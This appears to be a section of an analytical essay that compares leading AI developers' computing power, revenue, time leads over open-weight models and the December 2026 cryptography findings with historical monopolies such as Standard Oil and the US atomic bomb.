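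### Companies' computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best estimates of single developers' computing capacity, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) infers the totals from electricity capacity and spending, with some guesswork.

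Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at that time, assuming new chips take three months to install. OpenAI's share was therefore about 11%, with a likely range of 8% to 14%. The five largest American developers together had about 38%.

Standard Oil had 10% of American refining in 1870, and nine years later it and its allies had at least 90%, so a company with a small share may not stay small. But an AI developer gains share only if its computing capacity grows faster than the world's, which has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In a hypothetical from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of world capacity and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples, which would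 give them about 80% within five years.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). He reasons that they will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. But both projections are for two rivals combined. If they split 80% evenly, each would have 40%, a ratio of 1 to 1.5 against everyone else. Epoch AI also expects their growth to slow once they have absorbed most of the available chips, because they could then expand only as fast as the industry makes more chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

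The two companies also rent most of their computers, often from competitors. Anthropic rents capacity from Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and develops its own AI, and has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, another rival. Standard Oil had a firmer hold on its share because it owned its refineries and pipelines.

### Companies' revenue

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about 0.07% of world output, which is about $120 trillion. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

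Anthropic therefore seems close to Standard Oil, which produced at most a thousandth of world output. But revenue overstates a company's output, because part of it pays for things that other companies made. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026) and spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That leaves about $7 billion, or $28 billion annualized, which is about 0.02% of world output. Standard Oil was also very profitable, whereas Anthropic is still losing money and has promised to spend about eleven times its annual revenue on computing and related infrastructure in the coming years.

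Anthropic's market share is modest as well. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, August 2026) cited an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. Anthropic's $65 billion was then about a third of that. Standard Oil had nine-tenths of its market at its peak, and Judge Hand thought 33% was certainly not enough for a monopoly.

AI companies also overtake each other quickly. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was more than twice Anthropic's, but less than a year later Anthropic's was 1.6 times OpenAI's. By contrast, Standard Oil kept more than 60% of American oil refining for over thirty years.

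The argument for taking these companies seriously as future economic powers is their growth. You and Bye calculate, "very naively" and not as a forecast, that if the leading developers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. At its July-to-October growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would multiply by 2.4 in a year, short of tripling, and OpenAI's revenue did not grow at all between the end of September and the end of November. For now, every AI company is far below Britain's 9% of world output, and even further below half.

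### Leads in time

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough idea of how far the rest of the world is behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best closed models first reached the scores that open ones have now. On December 3, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

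The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, about sixteen times as long as Kimi's lag. But AI improves so much faster than most technologies that its capabilities can change a lot in three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete. For closed models, this task length doubles about every 5.5 months, so Mozilla converts an open-model lag of 4.4 months into a 1.74-fold difference in task length. The same formula works for the other leads.

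| Lead | Length | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 15 years | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models over open ones, general ability | 3 months | 1.01-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Closed models over open ones, cybersecurity | 6.5 months | 1.03-fold | 2.3-fold |
| A lead as long as the atomic monopoly | 49 months | 1.2-fold | 480-fold |

At today's pace of AI progress, a six-week lead gives the same proportional advantage as a four-year lead in an economy that doubles every 15 years. If AI capability started doubling every month, a three-month lead would make the leader 8 times as capable as its nearest rival, and a 6.5-month lead would make it 90 times as capable.

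This conversion treats power as growing smoothly, which was not true of atomic weapons. The Soviet Union had no bomb until August 1949, while a government using an open model today can do most of what the leader's customers can do, only less well. Factories also take time to produce weapons, so a country three months ahead in AI could build few drones or missile interceptors before its rivals had similar software. A short lead is more useful for hacking or further AI research.

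On a public measure of general ability, the AI leaders' lead is far shorter than the US atomic monopoly, and they are not the only ones with the technology. Their advantage may approach that monopoly in particular skills where a small difference in ability decides whether an attack works at all.

### The December 2026 cryptography discoveries

Finding flaws in the mathematics of encryption is one such skill. In early December 2026, in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that each had separately, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum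 computers.

An actor that alone could read its rivals' encrypted messages might have a large advantage. Here two companies made similar discoveries at about the same time, so neither had a monopoly. This suggests that such discoveries depend more on general capability than on one laboratory's secret idea. If so, other developers will probably make similar discoveries once their models are good enough. The announcement may also help them by showing that there is something to find, as Hiroshima did for Soviet physicists.

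Even without AI, secret discoveries in cryptography have not stayed exclusive for long. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of the RSA encryption method in 1973. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT invented the method independently in 1977. The agency's exclusive knowledge therefore lasted about four years, roughly as long as the US atomic monopoly.

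The new case is only weak evidence that AI discoveries will usually be shared. The two companies train similar models and read the same research, so their successes are not fully independent. Known cases also overrepresent shared discoveries, because a company or government that made an exclusive discovery and wanted to use it would not announce it.

The US government gained an advantage over other governments from the episode, because it learned of the weaknesses early and could decide whom to tell. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans briefed, confirmed the findings. But the US government seems to have depended on private companies for this information, whereas in 1945 it owned the bomb, the laboratories and the factories.

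The government also has less control over further research than it did then. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause this research and limit later work to a small team. Their joint statement announced no pause, though they said they had restricted access to the findings. This doesn't mean they could defy the government for long. *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing lists its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors. Like Standard Oil, Anthropic needs the state's courts and permission to operate, but it may know things that the state needs to learn from it.

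### Unreleased models

The three-month figure may understate both companies' lead, because Raschka compared open models with the best *public* closed ones, and both companies found the weaknesses with models the public cannot use. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both have internal models far more powerful than those they sell. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, its real lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is nine months. At a 5.5-month doubling time, that is about a 3-fold advantage instead of 1.5-fold.

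Holding models back can even make a growing lead appear to shrink. If the leaders released nothing for three months while open developers kept improving, the open models would catch up with the best public ones and the measured lag would fall to zero, although the leaders might have made just as much progress in private. Limited releases cause a similar problem. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of its Mythos model so they could improve their defences against cyberattacks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

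Public tests may also understate the leaders' advantage. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a test, deliberately or by accident, when its questions are public, and open developers may do so more. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its more favourable estimate is close to the average lag of four months that Epoch AI has found since January.

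Secret models need not add much to a company's lead, because followers can hold models back too. A Chinese company may have something better than the weights it publishes, and OpenAI and Anthropic may be hiding about equally good models from each other. The cryptography case suggests the two were close in at least one field. A company also cannot run a secret model on more chips than it has. OpenAI had 11% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer with that share would have needed to get more than eight times as much useful work from each chip as everyone else to match their combined capacity.
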